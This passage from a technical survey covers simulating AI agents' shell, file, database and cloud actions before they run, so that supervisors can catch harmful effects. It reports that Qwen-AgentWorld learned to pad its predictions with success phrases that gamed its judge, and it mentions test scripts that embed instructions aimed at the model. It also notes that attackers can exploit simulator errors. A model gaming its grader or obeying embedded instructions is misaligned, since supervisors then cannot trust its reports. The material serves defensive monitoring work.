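In plan mode, *consequence* blocks network calls and raises an error, because a made-up reply could make the program behave differently than it would with a real one. A program that catches all errors may then carry on as if it were offline, and the plan will describe that behavior instead of what a real run would do. The user can allow network access, but the setting is only on or off, so it presumably allows requests that change data as well as those that only read it. The package also won't copy a SQLite database larger than 512 MB into memory. For larger databases, its documentation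 recommends running the program for real against a restored snapshot.

An empty plan does not always mean that the program changes nothing. The program may have crashed at its first import, in which case the report includes a line with the error. Interception may also have failed, as it did in the early version that missed a dropped table. The package now does not start if, for example, another library has already replaced a function it needs to intercept. A builder could also have the simulator make one known change through each interceptor at the start, then check that the plan lists every change.

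### Dry-run flags

Tool developers can avoid interception altogether by building a dry run into the tool. Agent-First CLI's *Faithful Dry Run*, a design guide for command-line tools that agents use, recommends against writing the simulation as a separate function. Whenever someone changes the real function, they have to remember to change the other one, and sooner or later they won't. The guide recommends one path with a guard around each side effect:

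```python
for f in files_to_copy(src, dst):
    report("copy", f)
    if not dry_run:
        copy(f, dst)
```

A new rule about which files to copy now affects both modes automatically. The guide gives no measurements, but its reasoning is sound, though limited.

A guard still discards writes. If a later step counts the files in `dst` and deletes the source once they have all arrived, the dry run finds none of them there and reports no deletion. The tool must either work out all its changes before making any or give later steps a shadow state to read.

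The guarded line can also fail in ways the dry run never encounters. Agent-First CLI gives the example of `rsync`, whose dry run may list files that the real run can't write because it lacks permission. A dry run can check permissions in advance, but someone then has to keep that part of the simulation correct too.

A dry run should report what it can't predict. The guide proposes a field called `dry_run_level`. The value `syntax` means the tool checked only its input, and `state` means it also looked at the live system. Any operation the tool can't simulate gets the field `"unsimulated": true`. Ideally, each operation would have its own copy of these fields, because one script might copy files, which the tool can predict, and then call a payment service that has no test mode.

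The `check` command in *consequence* returns exit code 0 if it finds nothing to block, 1 if the plan destroys something, breaks the user's policy or ends in an error, and 2 if *consequence* itself could not proceed.

### Rules for commands that never run

A simulator can also predict a command's result without running the command, using rules like the one for `rm` given earlier. One way is to reimplement the commands. *just-bash*, a version of the bash shell written in TypeScript for AI agents, does this for about 80 commands. It can read a real project folder while keeping all writes in memory. It doesn't run real programs unless the user turns on optional features, so by default they can't change anything outside the simulation.

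But an agent may run a command that isn't on the list of rewritten ones, such as `git`, `make` or `npm`. Without network access, `curl` returns "command not found", so `curl -fO https://example.com/new.zip || rm -rf cache` deletes the cache in the simulation even if the real download would have succeeded. A simulator built on *just-bash* should stop at a missing command and report the result as unknown. It must also carry over variables and the working directory, which reset between calls. Even rewritten commands can differ from the originals. Vercel, a web-hosting company, warns in a tutorial that `grep` does not always produce the same output as the system's version.

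Other rules check a proposed command against the real workspace. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that predicts whether a coding agent's tool call will fail because the call assumes something untrue. For `python reproduce.py`, the program checks that `reproduce.py` exists in the working directory. If a script imports `DVC` from the package `dvc`, the program checks that `dvc` defines `DVC`. These checks take a median of 1.5 milliseconds.

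On 2,508 human-labelled calls, StateMirror caught 72% of the invalid ones, and 94% of its warnings were correct. Reading the real state of the workspace helped a great deal, since only 58% of warnings were correct in a version that listed the same assumptions but treated them all as false without looking. The 94% may not hold in ordinary use, because 56% of the calls in this test were invalid, compared with 8% in an earlier survey by Shan and colleagues.

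StateMirror missed 390 invalid calls. In 288 of these, it failed to extract what the call depended on, for example because a path was inside an option it didn't parse. Errors in checking the state itself caused only 13. Someone improving such a simulator should therefore probably work on how it parses commands before adding rules about files. When StateMirror can't determine an assumption, it lets the call pass. This is reasonable for a tool meant to save time, but a simulator meant to prevent harm should report that it couldn't determine the assumption.

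Writing rules by hand is slow, and the results contain mistakes. *Caruca* (Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues, 2025) reports errors in the rules for PaSh, a program that speeds up shell scripts by running parts of them in parallel. According to those rules, `grep` could always process pieces of its input separately. This is false for `grep -c`, which has to return a single count.

The Caruca system produces rules automatically. A language model extracts a command's options from its manual. Caruca then runs the command in a sandbox with many combinations of options and files, traces each run, and turns the results into rules about what must be true before the command runs and what will be true afterward. For `rm` alone, it generates 8,749,056 combinations. The rules were correct for 59 of the 60 commands that already had hand-written ones. The exception was `git`, which needs a repository that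 Caruca can't construct.

Lamprou and colleagues also collected 666,468 uses of commands from scripts on GitHub. Caruca had tried the exact text of 10% of them, or 98% if uses that differ only in their paths, numbers and strings count as the same. Treating them as the same is often fine, but a command's behaviour can depend on more than the type of path it is given. Caruca also doesn't vary environment variables, so it can't detect behaviour that depends on them.

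### File rules that adapters get wrong

An adapter that models a filesystem has to model paths, permissions and disks as well as commands. In each row below, a plausible rule gives the wrong answer.

| Situation | Command | Naive prediction | Real result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `settings.json` is a symbolic link to `/srv/shared/settings.json` | `echo '{}' > settings.json` | the project's own file changes | the shared file changes |
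| a folder on a Mac holds `README.md` | `echo hi > readme.md` | a new file appears | `README.md` loses its old contents |
| a Linux folder holds `café.txt`, with the `é` stored as two characters, and the command uses one | `rm -f café.txt` | the file is gone | the file remains, exit code 0 |
| `notes.txt` is read-only, but its folder is writable | `rm -f notes.txt` | permission error | the file is gone |
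| `/backup` is on a nearly full disk | `cp app.db /backup/; rm app.db` | a complete backup remains | only part of the database remains |
| `/mnt/usb` is another disk | `mv film.mp4 /mnt/usb/` | one instant rename | a copy, then a deletion |
| the folder holds a file named `-rf` | `rm *` | subfolders survive | subfolders are gone too |

A symbolic link is a file that points to another path. According to the Linux manual's *symlink(7)* page, an operation can act on the link or on its target. Opening a file for writing acts on the target, while the manual for OpenBSD, a Unix-like system, lists renaming and deleting among the calls that act on the link. If `settings.json` links to a shared file, `rm settings.json` would therefore remove only the link, and an adapter that first resolved every path to its target would wrongly report the shared file as deleted. `sed -i` writes the edited text to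 a new file and renames it over the old name, so by default it replaces the link with an ordinary file and leaves the shared file unchanged.

Links also change the meaning of `..`, which stands for the parent directory. If `current` links to `/srv/releases/42`, then `rm current/../old.log` deletes `/srv/releases/old.log`. An adapter that simplifies the path as text, as Python's `os.path.normpath` does, would wrongly predict that the command deletes `old.log` in the working directory.

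**Letter case.** macOS and Windows normally ignore case when looking up a file name but keep its original spelling. Linux normally treats `README.md` and `readme.md` as different files. An archive that contains both `Makefile` and `makefile` therefore unpacks to two files on Linux and one on a typical Mac, where the later file overwrites the earlier. Users can format a Mac disk to respect case, and Linux can ignore case in individual directories, so the adapter should test the directory concerned rather than infer the rule from the operating system.

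Unicode can represent `é` as one character or as an `e` followed by a separate accent. Most Linux filesystems compare names byte by byte, so a folder can contain two files whose names look identical. The current Mac filesystem, APFS, treats the two forms as the same name. Its predecessor stored names in the two-character form, so files copied from an old Mac to a Linux server may not match what an agent types. If an adapter converts all names to one form (Unicode normalisation), it predicts deletions that won't happen on Linux, but if it compares bytes, it misses deletions on a Mac.

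Deleting or renaming a file changes the directory that lists it, so the directory must be writable. Arch Linux's copy of the manual page for renaming lists an error for when it isn't. Overwriting a file in place requires write permission on the file itself. If `notes.txt` is read-only but its directory is writable, `rm -f notes.txt` succeeds and `echo x > notes.txt` fails. Shared directories such as `/tmp` usually also have a setting called the sticky bit. According to carta.tech's copy of the manual, only the file's owner, the directory's owner or a privileged process can then rename or replace a file there, even if everyone can write to the directory.

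**Full disks.** In the table's example, `cp` fails partway through, but the semicolon lets `rm` run anyway. With `&&`, the failed copy would prevent the deletion. Redirection can also lose data. In `./report > report.html`, the shell empties the old report before the program starts, so if the disk then fills up, the old report is gone and the new one is incomplete. A shadow state in memory has no disk to fill, so its adapter has to compare the size of the predicted writes with the free space and the user's quota.

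Within one filesystem, renaming a file onto an existing name replaces the old file in a single step, according to *RENAME(2)* in the Linux Programmer's Manual. If both names are hard links to the same file, the call does nothing and returns success, so an adapter that removes the old name is wrong. Between filesystems the call fails. `mv` then copies the file instead, and an interruption can leave the copy incomplete. An adapter can't rely on device numbers to predict whether the call will fail, because Linux also refuses renames between two mount points of the same filesystem, a common arrangement in containers.

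**Shell expansion and quoting.** In the table's last row, `*` expands to a list that includes `-rf`, which `rm` reads as options. Quoting prevents expansion, so `rm '*.log'` tries to delete a single file named `*.log`. An unquoted `*` normally skips names that begin with a dot, so `mv * ../new/` leaves `.env` behind.

The rules also depend on the shell. In bash, `rm log{1,2}.txt` deletes two files, but in dash, which Debian and Ubuntu use for `/bin/sh`, it tries to delete a single file named `log{1,2}.txt`. Some shells expand `!` even inside quoted arguments, according to Debian's manual for a tracing tool. Bash does this by default only in interactive sessions, so a command may behave differently in an agent's persistent terminal than in a fresh `bash -c`.

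A simulator can avoid many of these errors by letting the agent's own shell expand the command and then applying its rules to the resulting arguments. But expansion can run programs. For `rm $(./list-old.sh)`, the shell has to run `list-old.sh` to find out what to delete. That script may change files too, so the expansion also has to take place on a copy.

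## Language models that predict what a command will do

A language model can predict what a command will do without a hand-written rule for that command or a copy of the machine to run it on. But its prediction looks just as plausible when it lacks a fact that decides the outcome, so its mistakes are harder to notice than a crash.

Most of the evidence about these models comes from benchmarks. When Imgrund and colleagues published their security study in 2026, they knew of no publicly available agent system that relied on such a model.

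### Predicting the next observation

An agent's session is a series of actions, such as shell commands, and observations, the text that comes back after each one. A learned simulator takes this history, adds the proposed action and generates the next observation:

$$\hat{o}_{t+1} = f_\theta(c,\; o_{\le t},\; a_{\le t})$$

Here $a_{\le t}$ is every action up to and including the proposed one, $o_{\le t}$ is every observation so far, $c$ is a prompt that sets up the task, and $f_\theta$ is the language model. The classical formula given earlier takes the system's state as an input, but this one takes only the text the session has already displayed and whatever the builder puts in the prompt. For example, if nobody has listed a folder, the model has to guess what is in it.

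Suppose the agent has run `ls` and `cat tidy.sh`, and now proposes running `sh tidy.sh` to tidy old logs. The model can use the script and the file names in its history to predict that the terminal will show `Archived 3 logs`. Even if this prediction is exactly right, the supervisor won't learn from it that the script also overwrites `settings.json`, because the script prints nothing about the overwrite.

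A builder can find out what effects such a model predicts by adding follow-up commands. After the model predicts the output of the original command, the simulator has it predict what `ls` or `cat settings.json` would print. Each prediction is based on the earlier ones, so a mistake in one carries over to the next. The builder can also ask the model directly for a list of changed files, but then has to test that list separately.

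Language models can predict the effects of a command well. In one example, the command was `curl -s localhost:3000 | python3 -m json.tool`, which fetches data from a local server and formats it. The model inferred from the history that Node.js was missing, so the server had never started and nothing was listening on port 3000. It predicted that `curl` would print nothing and that the formatter would stop with a particular error about empty input. A set of rules would need entries for all of those programs to make the same prediction.

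The example comes from *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which introduced a model of the same name from Alibaba's Qwen team. The model's prompt can also include facts about the machine and instructions about what should happen. In one of the paper's prompts, the simulated machine has 2 GB of free disk space and a large package installation must fail while unpacking. A tester could use this to see how an agent reacts to a full disk, but the prediction can then be no more accurate than the instruction.

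### How CWM and Qwen-AgentWorld learned

Meta's FAIR CodeGen team released Code World Model (CWM) in September 2025. It has 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *CWM* (2025) describes two large collections of training data that show what code does when it runs.

One collection of CWM's training data consists mainly of Python traces. The team ran more than 120 million functions and logged the local variables before and after each line. The logs leave out global variables and external side effects, so `os.remove(path)` appears to do nothing, because `path` holds the same text afterwards. The other collection holds 3 million agent sessions in 3,150 software projects, each running in a Docker container. In these sessions, a language model tried to fix bugs by editing files and running shell commands, and CWM learned to predict both the model's actions and the system's responses.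 The team kept the sessions that failed, because a failed command also shows how the system behaves.

CWM's developers report that it scored 94.3% on CruxEval Output, a test of predicting what short Python functions return. This is little evidence of how well it predicts changes to files, since a function can return the same value whether or not it has deleted something.

Qwen-AgentWorld followed in June 2026. It covers seven kinds of environment: the terminal, software engineering tools, web search, Android, web pages, desktop operating systems, and tool calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. For Android, web pages and desktop operating systems, the model reads and writes a text description of the screen. The team used more than 10 million recorded sessions and built versions with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters.

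Training had three stages. The model first learned to continue recorded sessions. It then learned from 7,094 worked examples to reason about what the action would do before writing the observation. Finally, it trained on about 92,000 sessions with reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and makes high-scoring ones more likely. Most of the score came from another language model, which compared each prediction with the real observation.

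During that last stage, the model learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predictions, which raised its score from the judge without making the predictions more accurate. A supervisor would read the same phrase as a prediction that the action succeeds. In response, the team based a tenth of the score on rules that a program checks and told the judge to require exact matches wherever only one answer is possible.

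A judge also produced the headline results. It rated 2,170 predictions for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness, and the team scaled the average to run from 0 to 100. A rating of 58 therefore doesn't mean that 58% of the predictions were correct. A separate set of rule-based checks does give percentages. These are the results for the terminal:

| Model | Judge's rating | Rule checks passed |
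|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5 | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.7 | 68.1% |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 397B | 57.7 | 62.6% |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 35B | 54.0 | 54.5% |
| Qwen3.5, 397B, before this training | 55.3 | 51.8% |
| Qwen3.5, 35B, before this training | 46.1 | 36.8% |

The training clearly helped, especially the smaller model, but neither version is the best available predictor of terminals. Three general-purpose models passed more of the rule checks (the two in the table and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 64.4%), and a fourth, Claude Opus 4.8, received the judge's highest terminal rating, at 59.2. The Qwen team describe their larger model as second on the rule checks across all seven environments, but it is fourth in their own table.

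The judge also followed instructions that suit an agent's practice environment better than a safety check. Predictions of software versions and of file contents from before the session only had to be plausible, which is fair because the model had no way to know them. But someone deciding whether to let a command run needs to know what is in the real file, and a plausible but invented answer may be worse than no answer.

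The rule checks avoid some of this by using only cases with a predictable result. They test whether the model's output reports errors, reflects earlier changes and follows instructions about what to simulate. The smaller model still failed nearly half of the terminal checks.

### A test on 700 short scripts

Imgrund and colleagues tested these models on awkward cases. They had a free language model write 700 short shell scripts, 100 in each of seven categories, and ran them in a Docker sandbox with limits of 30 seconds and 512 MiB of memory. They then asked CWM and the smaller Qwen-AgentWorld to predict each script's exit code and printed output. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched exactly, except that an empty output also counted when the script timed out.

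| What the scripts contain | Qwen exit code | Qwen output | CWM exit code | CWM output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading names or structure | 100% | 91% | 90% | 31% |
| Comments with instructions to the model | 100% | 96% | 99% | 55% |
| Heavy computation | 72% | 48% | 56% | 31% |
| Chance or process timing | 94% | 31% | 92% | 9% |
| Recently changed commands | 95% | 41% | 85% | 9% |
| Facts from outside the script | 87% | 5% | 93% | 11% |
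| Very long output | 87% | 25% | 26% | 16% |
| **Overall** | **91%** | **48%** | **77%** | **23%** |

Accuracy was much higher for exit codes than for outputs, mostly because 612 of the 700 scripts exited with code 0. A simulator that always answered "exit code 0" would have scored 87%. Qwen scored about three points higher than that, and CWM scored ten points lower.

Splitting the results by how the scripts actually ended shows that both models lean towards predicting success. Qwen predicted the right exit code for 97% of the scripts that finished cleanly, 31% of those that ended in an error, and 49% of those that ran out of time or memory. For CWM the figures were 88%, 8% and 1%. Only 13 scripts ended in an error, so Qwen's 31% is four scripts and CWM's 8% is one. The 75 scripts that ran out of time or memory are stronger evidence of this tendency.

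This bias matters because shell commands often branch on failure. For example, `make test || git reset --hard` runs a project's tests and, if they fail, discards all uncommitted changes to tracked files. If the model wrongly predicts that the tests pass, it also predicts that the reset never runs. The lost work is then a missed effect, and a supervisor who trusts the prediction gives a false clearance. With `&&` in place of `||`, the same error would make the model predict a reset that never happens. This is a phantom effect, which is usually less harmful.

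The models were worst at predicting how long a script would run. Imgrund and colleagues reran the computation-heavy scripts with a one-hour limit and asked the models how long each would take. Both models underestimated the time in 95% of cases. CWM predicted less than one second for 90% of the scripts, and Qwen did so for 19%. After an hour, 21% of the scripts were still running. One of these computes a value of the Ackermann function, which is known for growing extremely fast. Qwen gave the correct answer, 65533, though the real machine was far from finishing the calculation. Qwen had probably learned the number during training.

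Very long output caused a different failure. Asked to simulate a loop that prints `hello` a million times, Qwen wrote the word 18,380 times and never reached the exit code. CWM often got stuck like this, which explains why it predicted only 26% of the exit codes correctly in a category where the scripts nearly always succeed.

These figures aren't error rates for everyday commands, because Imgrund and colleagues chose the categories to expose weaknesses. An ordinary session contains far more `ls` and `git diff` than race conditions. Exact match is also a harsh standard, since even a second real run of a script that depends on chance or the clock might not match the first. CWM was at a further disadvantage because it has no official terminal prompt and was given the one written for Qwen. The scores leave out changes to files, so they don't measure how often either model would miss a deletion.

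### Errors that training can and can't fix

Some errors come from misreading the code. One script looks like a standard binary search but moves a boundary the wrong way and loops forever. CWM predicted the output of a correct search, while Qwen detected the bug and correctly predicted no output. This kind of mistake therefore depends on the quality of the model, and better training should keep reducing it. Qwen's scores of 91% and 96% in the first two categories suggest that much of this improvement has already happened.

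Other errors come from facts that the model never had. The paper's opening illustration is a deployment script that cleans up old build files using the variable `$GITHUB_WORKSPACE`. GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests code automatically, sets this variable to the project's folder. The model assumes that it is set and predicts that the script will empty a folder inside the project. On the agent's own machine the variable is unset, so the path shrinks to `/bin` and the script deletes the system's basic programs. (This is a constructed example and not one of the 700 scripts, but the Steam updater failed in the same way.)

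The model's assumption that the variable is set is reasonable, because it probably was set in most of the scripts in the training data. More training wouldn't help, because the command and the history are the same on both machines. A model given only those has to make the same prediction for both, and it will be wrong for one of them. Checking the variable on the real machine takes a few milliseconds and shows which prediction is right.

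More knowledge can even make a prediction worse. In February 2026, version 9.10 of the GNU core utilities added a short option, `-A`, to `du`, which reports disk usage. Both models had learned what the option means and predicted that the command would succeed, but it failed because the sandbox had an older version without the option.

| Cause of the error | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
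| Code that differs from its usual pattern | a binary search that never ends | a better model |
| Output too long to write out | `hello`, a million times | running or summarising that part with ordinary code |
| Unknown software version | `du -A` | asking the real machine for the version |
| Unknown configuration | `$GITHUB_WORKSPACE`, or a network interface that doesn't exist | reading the variable or listing the interfaces |
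| Process timing | three processes writing to one pipe | reporting several possible outcomes |
| Run time | the Ackermann script | a time limit on the real run |

Such a table needs separate rows for random numbers generated from a fixed seed and from a system seed. If a script sets a fixed seed, its random numbers are the same every time, and a simulator can get them by running the generator. If the seed comes from the system, no simulator can predict them, but the harness can choose the numbers before the simulation and put them into the code, as long as the real run uses the same values. The harness can handle the date the same way.

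This trick doesn't work for process timing. In the pipe example, three background processes each write one letter, and the order of the letters depends on which process the kernel runs first. Qwen predicted `XYZ`, the order in the script, but the sandbox produced `YXZ`. Imgrund and colleagues suggest asking the model several times and comparing the answers. If the answers differ, that is at least a reason for the simulator to warn the supervisor. Agreement proves little, because language models are poor at imitating randomness and may predict the same order every time.

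Imgrund and colleagues cite the halting problem when discussing predictions of run time. Turing proved that no program can decide for every other program whether it will ever finish. The proof rules out a perfect predictor but still allows decent estimates for ordinary scripts. The models' estimates were very poor. A timeout on the real run limits the damage from a wrong estimate, but killing a script halfway can leave files in a state the simulator didn't predict, which can surprise the user.

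Anyone who can influence which commands an agent runs can also exploit these errors, so a learned simulator's prediction that a command is safe should never be the only safeguard against running a dangerous one.

### Writing the state down

A learned simulator normally tracks earlier changes only through the history in its prompt. If the agent deleted `build/` forty commands ago, the model has to find that command in the history and account for it. *Gecko* avoids this search by keeping the written state described earlier. If the state is "apples in cart: 3" and the call removes one apple, the new state is "apples in cart: 2", and the next prediction starts from there.

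Before Gecko predicts what a call will do, ordinary code checks that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right types. In the paper's test, this caught every such error. A language model then checks for arguments that have the right type but the wrong meaning, such as "Apple Inc." where a tool expects a stock symbol. This caught between 63% and 71% of these errors, depending on the model. If the simulated attempt doesn't complete the task, the agent tries again from the same starting state. A plan that succeeds in simulation then guides the real run.

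GPT-4o's score on BFCLv3, a benchmark of tool calling, rose from 76.9% to 84.6% when it could rehearse this way. This is evidence that the feedback is useful, but weaker evidence that the predicted state is right, which the team say they could not measure directly. As an indirect test, they had a language model judge whether GPT-4o's attempts at a task had succeeded. The judge recognised 96.7% of the successful attempts when given results from real tools and 91.3% when given simulated results. It recognised 87.5% of the failures in both cases.

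A written state is useful in an action simulator because a program can compare it with the real system and find the errors, which it can't do with a description within a model's reasoning. But Gecko's state summarizes progress on the user's task. In the log example, it would include the deleted logs and the new summary, but could easily omit `settings.json`, which had nothing to do with the request. A simulator meant to catch harm needs a state that covers everything the action can affect, including parts of the system unrelated to the request.

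### Looking up the real records

The written state still has to start from accurate information. In *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2026) let the simulator read the real system before it answers. They target a company workspace with millions of records, which nobody can copy or fit in a prompt.

Suppose the agent proposes to refund an order. The simulator can make up to six read-only requests before predicting what the refund call would return, and it uses each result to decide where to look next. It might open the order to find the customer's account, then open the account to find which refund policy applies. Because the simulator never makes the refund, several possible plans can be tested on the same live system at once without affecting each other.

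Li and colleagues show why choosing the requests one at a time matters. Suppose the answer lies at the end of a chain of $D$ lookups, and each lookup points to one of $K$ possible next records. A simulator that follows the chain needs at most $D+1$ reads. One that must choose all its reads in advance needs at least

$$\left(1 - \delta - \frac{1}{\beta}\right) K^D$$

reads, where $\delta$ is the error rate it may have and $\beta$ is the size of the answer in bits. With three lookups, ten candidates each, a 5% error rate and a 100-bit answer, that is 4 reads against 940. Real records are rarely arranged so unhelpfully, and a good search index would narrow the gap. The argument still explains why pasting a fixed summary of the system into the prompt tends to leave out the record that matters.

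The simulator can also run Python code on the text it has read. If the action replaces a word throughout a long document, the model writes a short program to make the replacement in the retrieved text, and the program's output becomes the prediction. This avoids the copying errors that a language model makes when it writes out a long document itself. When Li and colleagues removed the Python tool, results got worse on all three of their benchmarks.

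Those benchmarks cover customer service, everyday apps and office work. The agent drafted one or more complete plans inside the simulator, picked the best and carried it out outside the simulator. Li and colleagues ran their method on an ordinary 35-billion-parameter Qwen model and compared it with Qwen-AgentWorld, which was built from the same base. The ordinary model with lookups had a higher success rate in every comparison, by an average of 12.4 percentage points. With a single plan in the retail tasks, success rose from 36.8% to 63.2%, but on office tasks that use one app, it rose only from 60.2% to 61.3%.

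In this comparison, then, being able to look things up helped more than a large amount of specialised training. However, the comparison measures finished tasks, and an agent can finish a task despite a wrong prediction or fail despite a right one. None of the three benchmarks tests shell commands, but the lesson applies to them too. A simulator that ran `printenv GITHUB_WORKSPACE` and `du --version` before answering would have avoided two of the errors described above.

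Unlike a copy-on-write layer, this method always reads from the real, unchanged system. If step one of a plan deletes a record and step two looks it up, the live system will still return the record, and the model has to account for the simulated deletion. Longer plans require more of these corrections. A builder could combine the two ideas by keeping a list of predicted changes and having ordinary code apply them to the result of every read before the model sees it.

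### Training on what really broke

The remaining remedy changes what the model learns to predict. Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Software World Models* that an agent can see exactly the output it expected while something outside its view stops working. For example, a coding agent might rename a field in one service, update that service's tests and see them pass, while another service that still reads the old field fails. Even a perfect prediction of the terminal output would include only the passing tests and miss the failure in the other service.

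Their model therefore predicts a "blast set", the list of components that a change will break. To get training data, they restore a software system to a saved state, make one change, run the checks of every affected component and record which ones fail. Then they restore the same state and try a different change, so any difference in results comes from the change. They concentrate on places where earlier results contradicted the dependency graph, the map of which components use which.

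In reinforcement learning, a program scores each prediction against the failures that actually occurred. No language model grades the answer, so the model being trained can't raise its score by praising itself in the answer.

Su and colleagues compared the model's predictions with those of a simple rule that marks every component connected to the changed interface in the dependency graph. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are. On synthetic systems that the model had not seen in training, the model scored 0.571 and the rule scored 0.431. The rule was better at dependencies recorded in the graph, and the model was better at those missing from it, such as two services that share data, so it makes sense to use both. But 0.571 is a modest score, and the model did far worse at finding breakages through unrecorded dependencies in real software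 libraries. Its F1 score there was 0.142, or 0.198 when it also received information on how each component used the changed code.

With scores like these, a plain list of predicted failures is less useful than a list with probabilities. Su and colleagues ask the model for several predictions and take the share that includes component $u$ as its probability of breaking, $\beta_u$. If updating a component in advance costs $c_{\text{act}}$ and leaving it broken costs $c_{\text{dmg}}$, and no test is available, the agent should update it when

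$$\beta_u > \frac{c_{\text{act}}}{c_{\text{dmg}}}.$$

If updating a component takes 10 minutes and a breakage would waste 100, the agent should update any component with more than a 10% chance of breaking. If a 1-minute test can show whether the component breaks, the agent should run the test whenever that chance is between about 1% and 90%. When real checks are quick, the agent mainly uses the prediction to decide where to check.

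A component can get a zero and still break. With 20 predictions, the smallest probability above zero that the method can give is 5%, so a component with a 3% chance of breaking will often get a zero and go untested. The method also can't detect a mistake that the model makes in every prediction. If the model always wrongly assumes that a variable is set, a component that breaks when the variable is unset will get a zero however many predictions are made.

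The same way of collecting data would suit shell commands. A builder could run many commands on copies, record which files each one created, changed or deleted, and train a model to predict that list instead of the printed text. The model would then predict what a supervisor needs to know, and the builder could measure its recall and precision directly.

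## Predicting changes to databases, cloud services and outside systems

A simulator can copy a database much as it copies files. It can't copy a cloud account, but it can query the provider about what the account contains. It can neither copy nor query the bank that approves or refuses a card payment. The less of a system's state a simulator can access, the more its report has to describe the request instead of the result.

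### SQL in a transaction that never commits

Most relational databases group statements into transactions, which the user can roll back, or undo, until they commit. An adapter can therefore open a transaction on the real database, run the agent's statement, record what changed and roll back. The prediction then comes from the real data and the database's own rules, including triggers (code that the database runs when a row changes).

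Running `DELETE FROM customers WHERE last_login < '2023-01-01'` on a shop's PostgreSQL database might return `DELETE 412`, meaning that 412 customers were deleted. If the `orders` table has a rule that deletes a customer's orders along with the customer, thousands of orders may disappear too, and the 412 doesn't include them. The adapter should count the rows in every related table before it rolls back the deletion.

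Rolling back doesn't undo everything:

| In the trial run | After the rollback |
|---|---|
| a statement inserts, changes or deletes rows | the old rows are back |
| `nextval` takes a number from a counter | the number stays used |
| `setval` resets a counter | the counter keeps its new value |
| a trigger sends a request to a web service | the service has already acted on it |
| `DROP TABLE` in PostgreSQL | the table is back |
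| `DROP TABLE` in MySQL, which commits automatically | the table is gone |
| the agent's script contains its own `COMMIT` | everything before the `COMMIT` is permanent |

Databases use counters called sequences to supply values such as order numbers. According to PostgreSQL's manual, a rollback never returns a number to its sequence, because otherwise other users would have to wait for theirs. If a trial run creates order 1001 and is rolled back, the real run creates order 1002. The gap is harmless, but an agent that put 1001 in a draft email after the trial run has the wrong number.

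`setval` is more dangerous. According to Crunchy Data's *Sequence Manipulation Functions*, a copy of the PostgreSQL 16 manual, other transactions see the new value immediately, and a rollback doesn't undo it. If an agent proposes a script that resets the order counter to 1, simulating the script resets the real counter. The shop's next orders then fail because their numbers already exist.

A rollback can also hide an error. PostgreSQL can postpone some checks until commit, such as whether every order belongs to an existing customer. If the transaction never commits, those checks don't run, so the simulator may predict success for a script that will fail. The adapter can force these checks to run by executing `SET CONSTRAINTS ALL IMMEDIATE` just before it rolls back.

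A trial run holds locks until it ends, which can block other people using the database. A ten-second simulation of a change to the `orders` table can keep customers waiting for ten seconds.

### SQL on a branch

Running the action on a database branch avoids most of these problems. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) defines a branch as a named, isolated copy that can change independently and shares as much unchanged data as possible with its parent. On a branch, a script can commit changes, drop tables or reset counters without changing the real database. But the branch has the same triggers, addresses and passwords, so a trigger that calls a web service still calls the real one. To prevent this, the simulator has to cut off the branch's network access.

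Database systems create branches in different ways. Neon marks a point in the write-ahead log, PostgreSQL's running record of changes, and the branch shares everything before that point. Dolt stores data in a tree similar to Git's, so a new branch is just a new pointer. PostgreSQL 18 can clone a database almost instantly on certain filesystems, but only after disconnecting everyone from the original, so this method is a poor choice for a database in use.

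After creating the branch, the simulator also has to list what changed. Of the systems that Ang and colleagues compared, only Dolt fully supports a diff between branches. Xata has partial support, and Neon and TigerData have none. An adapter for those has to find the changed rows itself, for example by adding triggers to the branch to log every change.

Branching speed varies widely between databases. Neon took 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch and 1,500 times as long to switch to one, partly because it starts a new server for each branch. Dolt's reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. Xata and TigerData took so long to create branches that Ang and colleagues dropped them from the remaining tests. No system finished all five benchmark workloads within two hours.

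A simulator that checks one proposed script needs only one database branch, which it can delete afterwards. The workloads in this benchmark are much heavier. One has ten workers taking 100 steps each through a deep tree of branches, and another creates 1,000 branches at once. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) concludes from the benchmark that today's branchable databases do not support agentic workloads, which is too pessimistic for an action simulator.

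### What a small copy hides

Many teams have a test database with a small sample of the real rows, but simulations run on it can wrongly predict what an action will do to the real database. If the sample contains only last month's orders, a statement that archives all orders from before 2024 changes no rows in the simulation but perhaps 150 million in the real database. A new rule that forbids duplicate email addresses may succeed on the sample but fail on the real table because that table has duplicates.

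How long a change takes and what it locks are harder to predict. Adding a check to a PostgreSQL table locks the table while the database examines every row, but the supervisor sees only that the statement adds a check. If this takes 5 milliseconds on a sample of 10,000 rows, it would take 100 seconds on 200 million at the same rate. During that time nobody can read or write an order, so the shop is effectively closed.

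A full-size branch gives the right row counts and a fairer estimate of the time, but it doesn't show who would have to wait, because nobody else is using it. *BranchBench* leaves out concurrent users too. The simulator can fill part of this gap with read-only queries on the real database. It can count the rows that match the statement's conditions and look up which sessions are using the table. `EXPLAIN` estimates the work without running the statement, but `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` runs it, so an adapter that uses it by mistake on a `DELETE` will delete the real rows.

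### How `terraform plan` compares three descriptions

A simulator can read a cloud account and compute what would change, even though nobody can make a branch of the account. `terraform plan` works with three descriptions of the same infrastructure: the configuration, which the user or agent writes; the state, which is Terraform's record of the resources it manages; and the live resources. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, the command first reads the live resources to make sure the state is up to date. It then compares the configuration with the state and proposes actions that would make the live resources match the configuration.

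For example, suppose the configuration and the state both give a server's size as "large", but a colleague has shrunk the server to "small" in the provider's web console. The plan would make it large again. With the option `-refresh=false`, Terraform skips the reading step and reports no change. HashiCorp warns that this can produce an incomplete or incorrect plan, so an adapter shouldn't use the option to save time.

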